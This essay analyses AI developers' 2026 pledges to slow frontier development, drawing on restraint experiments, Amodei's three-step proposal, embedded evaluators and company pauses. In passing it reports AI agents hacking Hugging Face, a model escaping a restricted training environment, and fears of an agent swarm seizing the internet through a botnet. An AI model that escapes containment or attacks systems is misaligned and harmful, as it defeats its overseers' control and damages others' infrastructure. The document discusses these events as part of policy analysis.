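Experiments can test restraint without interference from events such as coups and budget crises. The psychologists Svenn Lindskold and Michael Collins tested Osgood's method in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978). Their subjects, alone or in groups of three, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose moves the experimenters controlled. The opponent used one of four strategies: competing, cooperating half the time, copying the subject's last move, or following Osgood's advice to announce its cooperative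 intentions and keep its word. Both individuals and groups cooperated most when the opponent followed Osgood's advice.

Restraint without any threat of retaliation did much worse in *The Effectiveness of Pacifist Strategies in Bargaining Games* (1965), by Gerald Shure, Robert Meeker and Earle Hansford. Two players had to send messages through a channel that could serve only one at a time, and each could use an electric shock to drive the other off. The experimenters' pacifist asked for a fair turn and refused to use the shock. Most subjects kept exploiting the pacifist, even after learning about this moral commitment.

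Unlike simply copying a rival, Osgood's method can end a deadlock. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two players who copy each other after a round of racing will race forever and each get 1 per round. Suppose one of them holds back for three rounds regardless. If the other keeps racing during those rounds, the first gets 0 instead of 1 in each and loses 3 in all. If both then cooperate for ten rounds, the first gets 3 instead of 1 in each and gains 20. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 3/20, or 15%. Students playing for small stakes would lose little if it failed, but an AI developer might lose its lead.

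### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research sharply that summer and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

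He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

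For the second step, Amodei preferred checkpoints to limits on computing power, which, according to Financial Express, he thought companies could get around more easily. For example, a model able to break out of ordinary security could go no further until its developer had shown that it was unlikely to escape. The third step could begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons and might one day reach a broad limit on AI development. He considered a broad limit unlikely soon because each country would be tempted to cheat.

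Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which was to let people watch, and left slowing down to later agreements. That was still more than it had offered in June, when, according to Tech Trenches, it pledged to slow down only if every rival did too.

### Promises and deeds

Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would also commit to independent evaluators with employee-like access: "we will do the same." Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

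| Company | What it said | What it had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It would admit embedded evaluators, and the industry must slow down | Admitted six METR staff; says it moved a pretraining run by at least six weeks |
| OpenAI | It would match the evaluators, and agreed on the need to pace development | Signed four narrower agreements with assessors; says it paused its most capable models in September |
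| Google DeepMind and xAI | Their leaders supported the plan | Signed the White House accord, with an outside auditor due by 31 December |

Anthropic took 33 days to turn its promise into an arrangement with METR, and OpenAI took 65 days to announce a weaker version. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to hide.

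Altman's promise was clearly a response to Amodei's. The reason for the November agreements is less clear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, and that California sued the company in the week it announced them. According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, OpenAI had also endorsed a House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. If OpenAI expected the bill to become law soon, it gave up little by acting early.

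### Has anyone slowed down?

Both companies have delayed specific work. Their first pauses came before Amodei's essay, and each followed incidents involving the company's own models. The pauses also followed an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of four leading developers asked the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that some in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

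The tighter security OpenAI introduced in August caused significant costs and delays, and its new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to a model's escape from a restricted training environment on 20 September, so it may not have been a response to Amodei's essay, even though it came soon afterward.

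Anthropic's six-week delay is different because, the company says, no incident caused it. The delay is also only partial, since Amodei acknowledges that smaller research projects continue and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If that is true, it is at least using the time for its announced purpose.

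Neither company has shown that its overall progress is slower. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the data end in late October, according to Scripps News, and mostly predate Amodei's call to slow down, so the estimate can't show that he broke his word. The delay is small compared with a speedup of that size. At twice the old speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks a year would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it used to make in 92. To return to its old yearly progress, it would have to stop for half the year. Even at 1.3 times the old speed, the bottom of METR's range as quoted by Mowshowitz, a company that took six weeks off would make about 60 weeks' worth of progress at the old rate.

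### What Anthropic paid

Anthropic gave up some secrecy, staff time and control over bad news when it admitted METR. Whether a dishonest company would do the same depends on the terms. Suppose a company that is hiding something gains 10 if it is believed and loses 50 if it is exposed. If evaluators with wide access have a 30% chance of finding the secret, the company's expected loss is 15, which is more than it stands to gain, so it will refuse to admit them. If it can choose narrow topics and approve whom they interview, the chance might fall to 5% and the expected loss to 2.5, so it will invite them in. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's, though a dishonest company of Anthropic's size might still expect six people to miss something. A dishonest executive could have made Altman's promise just as easily, and the same was true of Amodei's until the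 evaluators arrived.

The cost of the delay is harder to estimate. Anthropic's revenue is about $1.3 billion a week. If its next model would raise that by 10%, a six-week delay costs roughly $0.8 billion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, so a reputation for caution that lifted the share price by 1% would have brought in about the same amount. But its prospectus had described the delay as a risk, and investors may have paid less for the shares because of it. The jump in the share price on the day of Amodei's second essay is weak evidence either way because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

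Sceptics think Anthropic gave up very little. Tech Trenches notes that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before the share sale, so the products that earn money this quarter arrived on schedule. Other critics suspect that the company wants rules that would burden its competitors. UA.News reports that a leaked draft of a bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress strengthened that suspicion.

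Defenders point to the law Amodei now proposes. It would let a regulator ban the release of a dangerous model and would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. States could set stricter rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm. The law would apply to Anthropic too. The economist Alex Tabarrok adds that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas this argument is public.

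The proposed law is good evidence that the campaign is not all advertising, since a company that wanted only publicity would not need to ask for a regulator able to block its products. It doesn't rule out self-interest, because a rich market leader can bear the cost of regulation more easily than a small rival. The sceptics have a stronger case about the delay, because an untrustworthy company with a strong model already on sale could also have postponed a training run by six weeks, or claimed that it had.

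### Why observers are easier to match than delay

So far, rivals have also promised to admit observers, and OpenAI has partly done so. Both leading companies have also paused after accidents, but their own accidents are enough to explain those pauses. No rival has yet responded to Anthropic's unprompted delay with one of its own. OpenAI replied within hours by publishing its perplexity scores and proposing limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, but neither step postponed any training. But only a few days have passed, and Bush took almost six months to respond to Gorbachev's troop cuts with an offer.

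A company can admit observers and keep developing at full speed, even if its rivals admit none. Suppose admitting observers gains the company 3 if its rivals follow and loses it 1 if they don't. By the formula for the trust threshold, it needs to be only 25% sure that its rivals will follow, whereas the developer in the first section needed to be 80% sure before delaying its training. Admitting observers also satisfies several audiences, including the White House, Congress and worried employees.

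A promise to embed assessors is also easy to weaken. OpenAI could choose four assessors, set their topics and still call them embedded, whereas anyone could see that a promised six-week delay had lasted only three. A company can also admit observers without agreeing to do anything differently. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other measures, such as a duty to fix the faults the testers find.

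Observers could still make a delay easier to match by letting each company see that the other is waiting. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. METR's staff at Anthropic should be able to find out whether Anthropic's training run waits until January. None of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of confirming a pause at OpenAI, so if OpenAI announced a matching delay, Anthropic would have to take its word.
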